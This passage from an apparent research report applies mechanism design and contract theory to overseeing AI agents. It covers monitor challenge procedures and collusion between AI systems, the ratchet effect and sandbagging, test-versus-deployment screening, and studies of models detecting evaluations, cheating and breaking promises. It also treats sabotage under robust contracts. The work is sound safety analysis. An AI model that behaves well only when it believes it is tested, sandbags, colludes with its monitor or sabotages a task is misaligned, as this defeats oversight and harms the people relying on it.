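The agent gains autonomy as the information rent fades. Hidden action also becomes a bigger obstacle, because granting more control is worthwhile only if the agent uses it more intensively, and eventually the company can't provide a strong enough incentive for that. The verification rent is zero in this example. Tian notes that control doesn't necessarily rise every month, because the agent's type also changes.

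The restrictions would loosen on the same schedule even if the company never observed the agent's past conduct, so the gradual increase in autonomy here doesn't come from the company learning to trust an agent with a good record.

The result also depends on whether the company can collect payments from the agent. If the payments are only deductions from a training reward, the company doesn't benefit from them and has no reason to restrict control in order to collect more. It would choose the level of control that best served its own interests, which in this model is the same every month. Tian's calculation therefore supports staged autonomy only where the company gives or receives something it values, such as computing time or money.

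Tian's treatment of monitoring applies more widely. Being able to collect more evidence never hurts a company that can ignore it, but acting on more evidence can. In the earlier model of a test, the monitor always sees the agent's score perfectly, yet the agent sandbags twice as much if the company bases deployment on the score every time instead of half the time. The company should therefore decide how it will use a test before judging how informative the results will be.

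### Letting one AI system challenge another

A single decision can also have several stages. Challenge procedures use these stages to remove bad equilibria, such as the one in which two agents tell the same lie. Hudson's reading group used *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, by Yi-Chun Chen, Richard Holden and colleagues, to study these procedures as a possible way for one AI system to monitor another.

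The procedure is easiest to follow with the purchasing agent that has a bias of 0.4 and learns whether the right level is 0.2 or 0.8. Suppose a second AI system, the monitor, learns this too and cares only about its own reward. A simple version has three steps:

1. The agent reports "low" or "high".
2. The monitor may challenge a report of "high". If there is no challenge, the company spends 0.2 or 0.8, as reported.
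3. After a challenge, the agent loses 0.2 from its reward and chooses whether the company spends 0.8 or 1. The monitor gains 0.1 if the agent chooses 0.8 and loses 0.1 if it chooses 1.

The agent's choice in the last step reveals the right level. If the right level is 0.2, the agent's favourite amount is 0.6, so it chooses 0.8. If the right level is 0.8, its favourite is 1.2, so it chooses 1. The monitor therefore profits by challenging a false report and loses by challenging a true one. When the right level is 0.2, an honest agent loses 0.16. Lying would reduce this loss to 0.04 if unchallenged, but raise it to 0.24 if challenged. So the agent reports honestly, the monitor stays silent, and the company spends the right amount.

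A shared lie can't last here, because the monitor gains 0.1 by breaking it. This is an advantage over the rule of spending the lower of two reports, which could let a shared exaggeration last.

The weakness is that each system must place a lot of trust in the other's reasoning. The monitor challenges a lie only if it thinks the agent is more likely than not to choose 0.8 afterwards. An agent that is confused, or wants to punish the monitor, might choose 1. The agent reports honestly only if it thinks a lie has at least a 60% chance of being challenged, so it must be fairly confident that the monitor expects it to choose 0.8. A lie can itself undermine the monitor's confidence, because a rational agent wouldn't have lied and the monitor must now predict what an apparently irrational agent will do.

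Chen, Holden and colleagues reduce this problem by having both parties report at the same time and moving to a second stage only if the reports differ. Each party then has to trust the other's rationality only at the start, before anything surprising has happened. Their design also tolerates small errors in what the parties know. In laboratory experiments, it performed well at getting people to report honestly. Those results are weak evidence about AI systems, which may reason more consistently than people in some settings and less consistently in others.

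If the monitor were a copy of the agent, it could predict the agent's choice after a challenge, which would give it the confidence it needs, but it might also find it easier to collude. In the example, the lie saves the agent 0.12 and a challenge earns the monitor only 0.1. If the agent can offer the monitor something worth 0.11 to stay silent, both do better than they would by following the procedure.

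The company must also carry out the last step. After a successful challenge, it knows that the right level is 0.2 but has promised to spend 0.8 if the agent chooses 0.8. If the agent expects the company to break that promise and spend 0.2 instead, the agent has no reason to prefer 0.8 to 1, because 0.2 and 1 are equally far from its favourite amount of 0.6. The monitor can then no longer count on gaining by exposing the lie.

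## When the designer cannot bind itself or the AI cannot tell a test from real use

The challenge procedure fails when the company breaks its promise, and the same can happen to any rule under which the company learns something about an agent and then decides how to treat it.

### The ratchet effect

Suppose the company again has one of two equally likely agents. The more capable agent can handle orders up to 1 and has a bias of 0.3. The weaker one can handle orders up to 0.9 and has a bias of 0.1. In the first month, there is a special order that only the more capable agent can place. It is worth 0.1 to the company and 0.02 to the agent. In the second month, the company sets a spending cap and the agent makes the ordinary purchases.

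An agent that places the special order proves that it is the abler one. The company then sets its best cap for a bias of 0.3, which is 0.7, and the agent expects to lose 0.072 in the second month. If abler agents always say they can't place the order, the company learns nothing from a refusal, so it sets the common cap of 0.776 and the abler agent loses only 0.048. Placing the order gains the agent 0.02 in the first month but adds 0.024 to its loss in the second, so the agent hides its ability and the company loses the order.

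Economists call this the ratchet effect, where an agent that shows ability today faces harder terms tomorrow. If the company could commit to a flat cap of 0.776, whatever happens in the first month, that would be enough to stop sandbagging. But once an agent has placed the order, cutting the cap to 0.7 reduces the company's loss in the second month from 0.0556 to 0.054. An agent that expects this cut will refuse the order, so the company loses a benefit of 0.1 because it can't be trusted to forgo a gain of 0.0016.

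The company could instead pay a bonus in the first month, but the bonus must be larger the more a refusal reveals about the agent's ability. A bonus of just over 0.004 would cover the difference between 0.024 and 0.02. But if it persuaded every abler agent to place the order, a refusal would identify the weaker agent and lead to a cap of 0.9, under which an abler agent loses only 0.021. Hiding would then be worth 0.051, so the bonus would have to be 0.031.

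### Committing to one period at a time

In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (2020), Doval and Skreta study a designer that can commit to this month's rules but not to next month's. They cite earlier work on the monopoly sale of durable goods, in which a seller that can't commit to future prices loses essentially all its profit under some conditions, because buyers wait for price cuts.

The ordinary revelation principle fails when the designer cannot bind its future choices, because the agent expects the designer to use an honest report next month. Doval and Skreta solve this by separating what the agent reports to the mechanism from what the designer learns. The agent reports its type privately, and the mechanism produces an outcome for the month and a public message. Doval and Skreta prove that any result the designer and agent can reach in equilibrium, they can also reach with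 a mechanism in which the agent takes part and reports honestly, and the public message is the belief the designer should hold after seeing it, meaning a probability for each possible type.

The designer's problem then has four constraints. The agent must be willing to take part and to report honestly. The designer's later beliefs must average out to its initial belief. And because the designer cannot bind itself with a promise, whatever it does next month must be its best choice given the belief it then holds.

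The example of the two purchasing agents shows how telling the designer less can help. Suppose a test measures the agent's ability, but the company sees only one of two messages. The abler agent produces the first message with probability 3/4, and the weaker one produces it with probability 1/4. After the first message, the company should think the agent is 75% likely to be the abler one, and its best cap is 0.735. After the second, the chance is 25% and the best cap is 0.827.

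| What the company sees | Caps | Bonus needed for an honest test | Company's loss in the second month, before the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.776 | 0 | 0.0332 |
| One of the two blurred messages | 0.735 or 0.827 | 0.025, paid with the first message | 0.0328 |
| The exact result | 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.051, paid to the abler agent | 0.0313 |

Blurring the result halves the bonus but removes about three-quarters of the benefit of testing. Whether blurring is worthwhile depends on what else the company wants from the test. The weaker agent can't pass as the more capable one, so it never earns the bonus when the company sees the exact result, and earns it only a quarter of the time when the result is blurred.

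An outside evaluator could do the blurring by running the test and passing on only the message, but a developer that runs its own tests has the full logs. Doval and Skreta note that they don't cover designers who can't commit even to the rules of the current mechanism, and a developer that can read what it promised to ignore is close to being such a designer.

AI developers also have powers that the designer in this model lacks. After an AI system reports, its developer can restrict, replace or retrain it. Restriction fits the model well because it only changes next month's terms, but retraining fits less well. Their second theorem lets the agent's type change over time in ways that depend on what the designer does, but the agent's payoff each month depends on its type that month. Such an agent has no objection to the change in preferences itself. The agent in the cheap talk example, which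 pretended to be honest to avoid retraining, judged the future by the preferences it had at the time, so it had a further reason to hide them.

### Promises that a developer can revise

A developer can rewrite the promises in its public policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a familiar problem in the theory of commitment, because a company loses the most by pausing when rivals are close behind, and that is when it most wants to be free of its promise.

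Anthropic made that pledge to the public. A promise to an AI system, such as not to restrict it for admitting an ability, is easier to break, because the system can't sue or publish a complaint and may no longer be in use. If the system doubts the promise, the company must offer more. The more capable agent needs a bonus of 0.051 to accept a cap of 0.7 instead of 0.9, so if it thinks it has only a 25% chance of receiving the bonus, the company has to promise about 0.2.

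A developer's reputation can make its promises believable. It deals with one model after another, and later models may learn from their training data how it treated earlier ones. Suppose breaking its promise on the cap would make every later agent hide its ability. The developer would then lose an order worth 0.1 with each abler agent, or an average of 0.05 per agent. If it discounts each successive agent by a factor of 0.9, its total loss is 0.45, far more than the 0.0016 it saves by breaking the promise. But reputation deters a breach only if later models find out about it and expect the same treatment.

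Another option is to put the reward out of the company's reach, for instance by having a third party hold computing time for the system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that credible commitments help most where trust is essential but hard to establish, and that they can backfire by leaving no way to change course. For example, a developer that irrevocably promised not to retrain a system for admitting an ability couldn't retrain it if the ability turned out to be dangerous.

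The AI system may also have to promise something, such as good conduct in return for a reward it has already received. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models announce what they would do in six standard games and then act in private. The models broke their promises in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually showed no sign in their output that they were aware of doing so. Each game was played once, so breaking a promise had no later consequences, and the rate might be lower in a continuing relationship. The results also don't show whether a model would believe a developer's promise. Testing that would require varying how credible the promise was and checking whether the model disclosed more.

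### If this might be a test

A company that can't make its promises believed may still be able to influence an agent that doesn't know whether its actions are real. Suppose misconduct gains the agent 9 in real use and costs it 1 in a test. If p is the probability that the agent assigns to being in a test, misconduct doesn't pay when

9(1 − p) ≤ p, or p ≥ 0.9.

The company therefore needs at least nine tests for every real task, and the agent must be unable to distinguish them from it. If misconduct would gain the agent 99, the company needs 99 tests for each real task. Raising the penalty for failing a test proportionally reduces the number needed, so with a penalty of 3 and a gain of 9, three tests for each real task are enough.

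This simple case assumes that the company can impose a penalty. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a company that can't punish or restrict the agent and can only decide whether to deploy it. The agent is either aligned or misaligned. Once deployed, it takes either a good action, worth G to the company, or a bad one, worth -1. Without deployment, everyone gets zero. The aligned agent wants what the company wants. The misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one, so it would rather not be deployed than behave well.

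Before it decides, the company runs N simulations of the task. If a misaligned agent can recognise the simulations, it behaves well in all of them and badly afterwards, so testing achieves nothing. To prevent this, the company removes the agent's memory between rounds and makes the simulations look exactly like the real task. A developer can do this with an AI system by running copies of it or returning it to an earlier state. The agent knows the rules but not which round it is in, so it can't behave well for the first N rounds and then stop. It can only choose one probability, γ, of taking the good action, and γ is the same in each round.

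### Screening and discipline

Suppose the company deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all N tests. A misaligned agent's expected payoff is γᴺ[R − (R + 1)γ]. The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is what deployment is then worth to it. If it always behaves badly, it never passes, and if it always behaves well, it gets −1. Its best choice is

γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

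The table shows the results when R is 9, the good action is worth 0.1 to the company, and the agent has a 20% chance of being misaligned. Without tests, the company wouldn't use the agent, because deploying it would give the company −0.12 on average.

| Tests | Chance that a misaligned agent behaves well in each | Chance that it passes them all | Company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 45% | 0.035 |
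| 10 | 0.82 | 13% | 0.077 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 4.6% | 0.079 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.2% | 0.080 |

With more tests, the agent is more likely to be in a test at any given moment, so it behaves better in each. But the company also has more chances to catch it, and Chen and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger. The company's payoff approaches 0.08, what it would get if it could see which agents were aligned, and Chen and colleagues call this screening.

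The misaligned agent never behaves well with a probability above R/(R + 1), here 0.9, because deployment would then have negative value for the agent. This limit on how often the agent behaves well is a different quantity from the 90% belief in the simple case, although the formulas look alike.

If the good action is worth more, say G = 1, the company may want to deploy even misaligned agents. It can run a large number of tests and deploy any agent that behaves well in slightly less than 90% of them. A misaligned agent does just enough to pass, so it also behaves well about 90% of the time in real use and is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the company. The company gets 0.96 on average, compared with 0.8 from perfect screening. This approach, discipline, beats screening whenever R is greater than 1/G. Where one bad action could be a catastrophe, G is tiny compared with the harm, and only screening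 makes sense.

Disciplining a misaligned agent requires the company to make a promise it will keep, but screening doesn't. In the first example, passing 50 tests lowers the chance that an agent is misaligned from 20% to about 0.05%, so the company wants to deploy it even without having promised to. To keep a misaligned agent behaving well 90% of the time, however, the company must threaten to reject one that behaves well only 85% of the time, even though it would gain 0.7 by deploying it. If the agent expects the company to give in, it behaves worse. In equilibrium, it behaves well only half the time and is worth nothing to the company, so the company's payoff is the same as under perfect screening.

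Commitment matters much more when the agent keeps its memory, so removing that memory can partly substitute for commitment. A company could leave the agent's memory alone and draw the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 99. A misaligned agent would rather misbehave at once than risk having to behave well in the real task, so it reveals itself in the first round, which is real only 1% of the time. But if the draw is zero, the company has to deploy an untested agent, at an expected payoff of −0.12. It would rather draw again, and the agent knows this. Chen and colleagues prove that when the agent remembers everything and the company can't commit, testing never improves on deploying or rejecting the agent based on the company's initial belief.

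Their results also require that the company can simulate the task and tell good actions from bad ones in the simulation, which is easier for a mathematical proof than for a project lasting months. A misaligned agent may have less reason to behave well if it expects the company to replace it, after a failure, with another system that has similar goals. They leave this case for later work. They also acknowledge that repeatedly running a system with altered memories may be unethical if AI systems have welfare.

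### What happens when the agent recognises tests

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, and the company runs nine tests for every real task. When the agent sees no sign of a test, the probability that it is in one is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.09), or two-thirds. This is below the 90% needed to deter it, so it misbehaves. To reach 90%, the company would have to run 41 tests for each real task. If the agent recognised 99% of tests, the company would need 810.

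Screening holds up better than deterrence when the agent can recognize some of the tests. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still becomes perfect as the number of tests grows, provided that anything the agent might see in real use also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. The guarantee fails if no test ever looks real. Even when it holds, screening takes more tests. If only one test in a hundred looks real, a misaligned agent can safely behave well in the other 99, so a thousand tests catch it about as often as ten that all look real.

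*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), by Vojtěch Kovařík, Vincent Conitzer and three co-authors, argues that evaluations must allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason about them. By 2026, many models could at least understand their circumstances. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the four open-source models would pick out the test about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, judging a finished transcript is a different task from noticing a test while taking it.

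OpenAI studied whether models can tell a test from real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test checked whether the models respected warnings. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

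These models didn't behave like the misaligned agent in the theory. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Many guessed the test's purpose wrongly. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, whereas telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its results substantially. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

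The theory doesn't consider accidental failures in screening, because an aligned agent in the model never fails a test. A well-meaning system that misreads one test in a hundred would pass all 50 only about 60% of the time, so a company that required a perfect record would reject many systems it ought to deploy.

Anthropic uses a different measure, which examines a model's internal state as well as its words. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema also says that the card is confusingly worded and gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes behaviour.

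There is some early evidence that telling a model it is being tested can make it cheat less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's response is what the theory predicts for a strategic agent. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one environment. The added line also hints at what the test is for, and that kind of information mattered in OpenAI's experiment.

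All these rates may be too low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring.

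Making tests more realistic has had some success. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments with traditional hand-written tests of GPT-5.2. On three measures of awareness, the rates in the simulations were within 2.6 times those in real use, much closer than in the traditional tests. But a model can still recognize a simulation, for example when a simulated tool returns inconsistent answers. OpenAI finds that each generation of its models is better at spotting such flaws, according to Infobae's report on the company's *How we measure alignment* (2026). A test that one model takes for real use may therefore look artificial to the next.

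## When the AI may have unknown actions: robust contracts

Even a perfectly realistic test can only check for misconduct that somebody thought of. Caps and charges on particular actions have the same limit, and AI systems sometimes do things nobody listed. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an OpenAI evaluation in which a model deceived a human assistant into helping it with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. A designer who can't list every possible action can still look for a rule that works tolerably well whatever the agent can do. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, finds the best such rule for a designer who can measure only what the agent produces.

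### What a share of the output guarantees

Suppose the company asks an AI agent to find savings and pays the agent a share s of them in computing time, which the agent can use as it likes. The company knows one method that works, collecting rival quotes. This saves 100 on average and uses 25 of the agent's own computing time, both measured in thousands of pounds. The agent may know other methods, but the company doesn't know what they are or how likely they are. It judges each contract by the lowest average payoff the contract could bring, assuming the agent does what is best for itself.

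1. By collecting quotes, the agent can earn 100s − 25. Having other methods can't make it worse off, so it earns at least this much whatever it does.
2. Let Y be the average saving from the method it chooses. The agent receives sY, and no method has a negative cost, so sY ≥ 100s − 25. Dividing by s gives Y ≥ 100 − 25/s.
3. The company keeps a fraction 1 − s of the savings, so it gets at least (1 − s)(100 − 25/s).

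For a known action with expected output E and cost c, the guarantee is

(1 − s)(E − c/s) = E + c − sE − c/s.

A higher share gives away more of the output but makes poor methods less attractive to the agent. The derivative of the guarantee with respect to s is c/s² − E, which is zero at s = √(c/E). At that share, the guarantee is (√E − √c)². In the example, the best share is √(25/100), or one half, and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25.

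| Agent's share | Company's payoff if the agent collects quotes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 11.7 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 16.7 |

With a half share, the company can't be sure of more than 25, because the agent might have a method that costs it nothing and saves slightly more than 50. The agent would prefer that method to collecting quotes, and the company would keep about 25.

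### Why a share does better than a bonus

Suppose instead that the company pays a flat bonus of 50 whenever savings reach 60, and that collecting quotes always saves at least 60. The agent still earns 25 by collecting quotes. But the agent might also have a free gamble that saves 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise. On average, the gamble would earn the agent slightly more than 25 and leave the company with about 5.

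Carroll's proof shows how to improve on any contract of this kind by replacing it with a linear one. On a plot of payment against savings, the new contract is a straight line that never falls below the old one and touches it at the outcomes that occur in the worst case. Here the line runs from zero through the point where the agent saves 60 and receives 50, so the agent's share is five-sixths. The agent now receives at least as much as before at every level of savings, so collecting quotes is worth more to it, and the company's payoff is always one-fifth of what the agent receives. The guarantee rises from 5 to 11.7, and cutting the share to one half raises it to 25. Carroll proves that this construction works for every contract, so no quota or sliding scale can guarantee more than the best share does.

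The company knows very little about what the agent will do, but it knows the agent can secure 25 for itself. With a half share, the company gets a pound for every pound the agent receives, so the agent can't do well unless the company does too. Under the bonus scheme, the agent could earn its 25 in ways that left the company with almost nothing. Novikov says that under a linear contract any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the designer. This claim is too strong if the benefit is measured against the known action. A free method that saves 51 leaves the agent slightly better off than collecting quotes does, but roughly halves what the company keeps. The share only prevents the company's payoff from falling below the guarantee.

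The result still holds if the company assumes the agent has at most one hidden method. Carroll also proves that the company can't raise the guarantee by offering a menu of contracts from which agents with different abilities would choose differently.

The contract must never charge the agent, since an AI system usually has nothing to pay with. If the contract could charge the agent, the company would sell it the whole project for 75 and let it keep all the savings. The company would then be sure of 75, and the agent would just break even by collecting quotes.

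### The landlord's half share

Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978) had reached a similar result decades earlier in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, which studies a landlord who decides what share of the crop a worker may keep. In the main case, producing y costs the worker ay² in effort, and the landlord doesn't know a. A worker who keeps a share k produces k/(2a), so the landlord receives k(1 − k)/(2a). This is largest at k = 1/2, whatever a is.

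A landlord who knew a could pay the worker just enough to cover its effort and get 1/(4a). With the half share, the landlord gets 1/(8a), which is half as much whatever the value of a. Hurwicz and Shapiro prove that no other scheme guarantees as large a fraction, even if payments can jump at certain levels of output.

Hurwicz and Shapiro's half share matches Carroll's here only because of the numbers in the savings example. If collecting quotes cost the agent 1 instead of 25, Carroll's best share would be 10% and the guarantee 81. Carroll's designer needs to know one productive action but nothing about the general shape of the agent's costs, whereas Hurwicz and Shapiro's result depends on that shape and on the landlord knowing very little else. In an earlier version of their paper (1977), they show that if the landlord knows an upper or lower limit on a, some other scheme does at least as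 well as the half share with every worker and better with some.

### Sabotage

Carroll assumes that output can't fall below zero and that the agent values no action for its own sake. Either assumption could fail for an AI system. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, for instance, models an AI agent that divides its capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score the agent values.

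Suppose the agent can commit sabotage that is worth 30 to it but saves the company nothing. With a half share, it earns only 25 from honest work, so it commits the sabotage and the company gets nothing.

A higher share can restore part of the guarantee. If an unknown action can give the agent a private benefit of up to B, the company should replace the cost c with c + B in Carroll's formulas. With B at 30, the best share is about 0.74 and the guarantee is 6.7. When B reaches 75, the whole surplus from collecting quotes, no contract guarantees the company anything. Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit agents with very large private benefits, such as those that could steal all the output.

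Sabotage can also destroy value. Suppose the agent receives half of any savings but pays nothing towards losses. It finds a free gamble with an even chance of saving 120 or losing 1,000. The agent expects to earn 30, so it prefers the gamble to collecting quotes, and the company expects to lose 470. If the possible loss were 10,000, the company would expect to lose 4,970. The company's worst-case expected loss has no limit, even though this agent isn't trying to do harm.

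If the company knows the largest possible loss, D, its best contract pays a share of everything above −D, so that the agent loses pay whenever it causes a loss. The guarantee in the example is then

125 − 10√(100 + D).

This reaches zero when D is about 56. Beyond that point, the company can guarantee itself more by not using the agent at all.

The calculation is different in training, where a reward need not cost the company anything and can be negative. Suppose the company keeps all the savings and gives the agent a reward of r per unit saved, with an equal penalty per unit lost. By the same steps used to derive Carroll's guarantee, average savings are then at least 100 − (25 + B)/r. With r at 10 and B at 30, this is 94.5, however large the possible losses are. But this holds only if the reward counts every loss and the penalty still matters to the agent after it acts. An agent that can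 forge the savings record earns the reward without saving anything, and one that escapes the company's control may have little to fear from a penalty. After deployment, the company can usually do no more than withdraw access, which again limits how much the agent can lose.

### Less harm or more usefulness

UK AISI notes that Carroll's result excludes actions like corporate sabotage, which designers shouldn't rule out for AI agents. It lists as an open problem which mechanism is best when lowering the probability of harm also makes a model less useful.

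Carroll's formula illustrates part of the trade-off. Suppose the company can restrict the agent's access, and that doing so reduces both the average saving from the agent's known method and the largest loss the agent could cause. The method's cost stays at 25, and the company uses the contract with the best guarantee in each case.

| Restrictions | Average saving | Largest loss | Company's payoff if the agent uses the known method | Guarantee |
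|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | −66 | −207 |
| Moderate | 80 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Tight | 60 | 0 | 21 | 7.5 |
| Very tight | 40 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |

Without restrictions, the company loses money even when the agent behaves well, because making the agent care about a loss of 1,000 costs more than its work is worth. Tight restrictions give the best guarantee, but moderate ones leave the company better off if the agent has no harmful methods. The choice between them depends on how likely the agent is to have harmful methods. UK AISI's question includes this probability, but the worst-case calculation leaves it out.

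Nobody seems to have published a solution. Bergemann and colleagues assume the designer knows every conceivable action, and leave Carroll's kind of robustness to future work. A 2025 paper by Bergemann, Tan Gan and Yingkai Li comes closer in one respect, because its designer minimises worst-case regret without knowing exactly what evidence an adviser can produce or what the adviser wants. But the paper concerns an adviser who persuades, not an agent that can do damage directly.

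### Methods the agent can hide

Sometimes the agent can use a method only with the company's permission, so the company has to find out which methods it doesn't know about. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies an agent that can hide options but can't invent them. Once the agent reveals an option, the designer (here, the company) can see exactly what each side would get from it.

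If the company knew which methods the agent had, it could threaten the agent with the worst treatment available unless the agent revealed them all. Gan and Li call this "shoot-the-agent". When the company doesn't know, it could end up punishing an honest agent that has nothing more to reveal.

For example, suppose the company faces one of three equally likely agents, which know one, two and three methods. Each agent knows every method the less able ones know. If the company used the methods in whatever way suited it best, the agents would get 5, 8 and 3 hours of computing time, respectively. The most able agent would therefore hide its third method to get 8 hours. To prevent this, the company must ensure that an agent never loses time by revealing more methods. If the company's loss is the squared difference between the hours it gives and the hours it would ideally give, the best schedule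 is 5, 5.5 and 5.5 hours.

Gan and Li prove that the best rule always has this form when more able agents have all the options of less able ones. Over some ranges of ability the designer acts as if it had full information, and over the others the agent's payoff stays flat. Keeping the payoff flat takes more than the extra computing time. The company also has to use the third method less profitably than it could, because the most profitable use would leave the agent with only 3 hours. The logic is similar to that of the common cap for agents that can sandbag, and it depends just as much on the company keeping its word.

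A menu doesn't help Carroll's designer, but asking about hidden methods helps here because the company can check each method and controls whether the agent uses it. The model doesn't cover an AI system that conceals a way to disable its monitoring and then uses it without permission. Gan and Li's rule can therefore recover usefulness that an agent would otherwise withhold, but it doesn't protect against sabotage.

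### Is the worst case too cautious?

Critics often object that worst-case rules ignore probabilities. Suppose the only hidden method the agent might have is a free shortcut that saves 40. With a half share, the agent ignores the shortcut and the company keeps 50. With a 26% share, the company keeps 74 if the shortcut doesn't exist and about 30 if it does. The lower share is better on average unless the chance of a shortcut is above 54%. If the company could describe the shortcut in advance, it would do better to pay about 42%. That is just enough to deter the agent from using the shortcut, and the company keeps 58 whether or not the shortcut exists.

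Linear contracts can also perform badly when the designer knows more about the agent's possible actions. Novikov reports that, in one computational model, their worst-case shortfall from the best contract grows in proportion to the number of actions. They therefore offer a weak guarantee for an AI agent with thousands of possible actions if the designer knows them all. Carroll cautions against using the theorem to justify linear contracts in models where the designer knows every action.

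Carroll's defence doesn't assume that designers are extreme pessimists. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) quotes his description of the result as a "formalization of a robustness property of linear contracts". Real decision-makers often can't write down their whole problem, and Carroll suggests they may settle for a rule that does reasonably well across many approximate versions of it.

Other results support linear contracts under different assumptions. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes a second worst-case theorem, in which linear contracts are again the best choice when the designer knows the cost and average result of every action but not how widely the results vary. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (2022) replaces the worst case with probabilities for the agent's cost of effort. Linear contracts then come close to the best possible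 if the designer is uncertain enough about that cost, but they can fall well short if the designer knows it exactly. The case for linear contracts is therefore strongest when the designer understands the agent poorly, as developers of new AI systems often do.

Carroll considers only contracts that the designer fixes in advance, but Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that choosing at random between linear contracts gives a strictly better guarantee whenever Carroll's best share is above zero. For example, the company could toss a coin between shares of 40% and 60%, which separately guarantee 22.5 and 23.3. The toss guarantees about 29 because no single hidden method is the worst for both shares. The most damaging free method under the 40% share saves 37.5, but an agent with a 60% share would not use it. This works only if the agent's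 methods are fixed before the toss. If the agent can search for new methods after learning its share, the guarantee falls to about 23, less than the 25 from a fixed 50% share.

The designer can also minimise regret, the difference between what it gets and what it could have got with full information. Hurwicz and Shapiro's fraction is a measure of this kind. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies worst-case regret to a designer who relies on a biased agent and doesn't know how likely different circumstances are. The best rule combines a default action with a range of actions the agent may choose from. A gap separates the two, and the limits are randomised. Because regret includes lost opportunities, a designer who uses it has less reason to forgo a large benefit to avoid a small loss.

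The plain worst-case rule is hardest to accept when sabotage is possible. In the savings example, the company must not use the agent under this rule once the possible loss exceeds 56, even if the chance of such a loss is one in a billion. *Friend or Foe* (2025) offers a less absolute approach for designers who don't know whether an AI is aligned. It calculates each policy's worst-case and best-case payoffs and identifies the policies where neither payoff can be raised without lowering the other. The designer can then choose how much weight to give each payoff. A company can reasonably give the best case a good deal of weight if the loss is a failed order, but even a small weight on the worst case may rule the agent out if the company could never recover from the loss.

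## When the AI's beliefs and alignment are unknown: robust mechanisms

Carroll's contracts protect a designer who doesn't know what an agent can do. A designer may also misjudge what the AI systems believe, or have little idea whether a system is aligned.

### Why misjudged beliefs break a mechanism

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, want the same computer, and the company wants to give it to the one whose work is worth more. Each agent knows the value of its own work, and the company considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If each agent has the same beliefs about the other's value as the company does, each bids half its own value, because a higher bid would improve its chances too little to justify paying more. The agent whose work is worth more then gets the computer, and the company can double the bids to learn both values.

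Now suppose A believes that B's work is never worth more than 5. A expects B to bid at most 2.5, so A never bids more than that. If A's work is worth 8 and B's is worth 6, A bids 2.5 and B bids 3, so B gets the computer even though A's work is worth more. The company knew what both agents wanted, and its only mistake was about what A believed. Under Vickrey's rule, A would have bid 8 whatever it believed about B's work.

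Peer scores have the same weakness, and it may matter more with AI systems than with people, because a different prompt can change what a model appears to believe.

### Honesty whatever the others know

Vickrey's rule works when each agent knows its own value, but sometimes that value depends on what other agents know. Suppose A and B have each tested a different half of a dataset that both would use. To each agent, the computer is worth that agent's own test result plus γ times the other's, where γ is 0.5. If A's result is 6 and B's is 4, the computer is worth 8 to A and 7 to B.

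The company can ask both agents for their results, give the computer to the agent that reports the higher one, and charge that agent what the computer would be worth to it if its result only equalled the other's. A pays 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 and gains 2. If A's result were 3, the computer would be worth 5 to A, but A would still pay 6 if it lied to win. A therefore does best by being honest, whatever B's result is.

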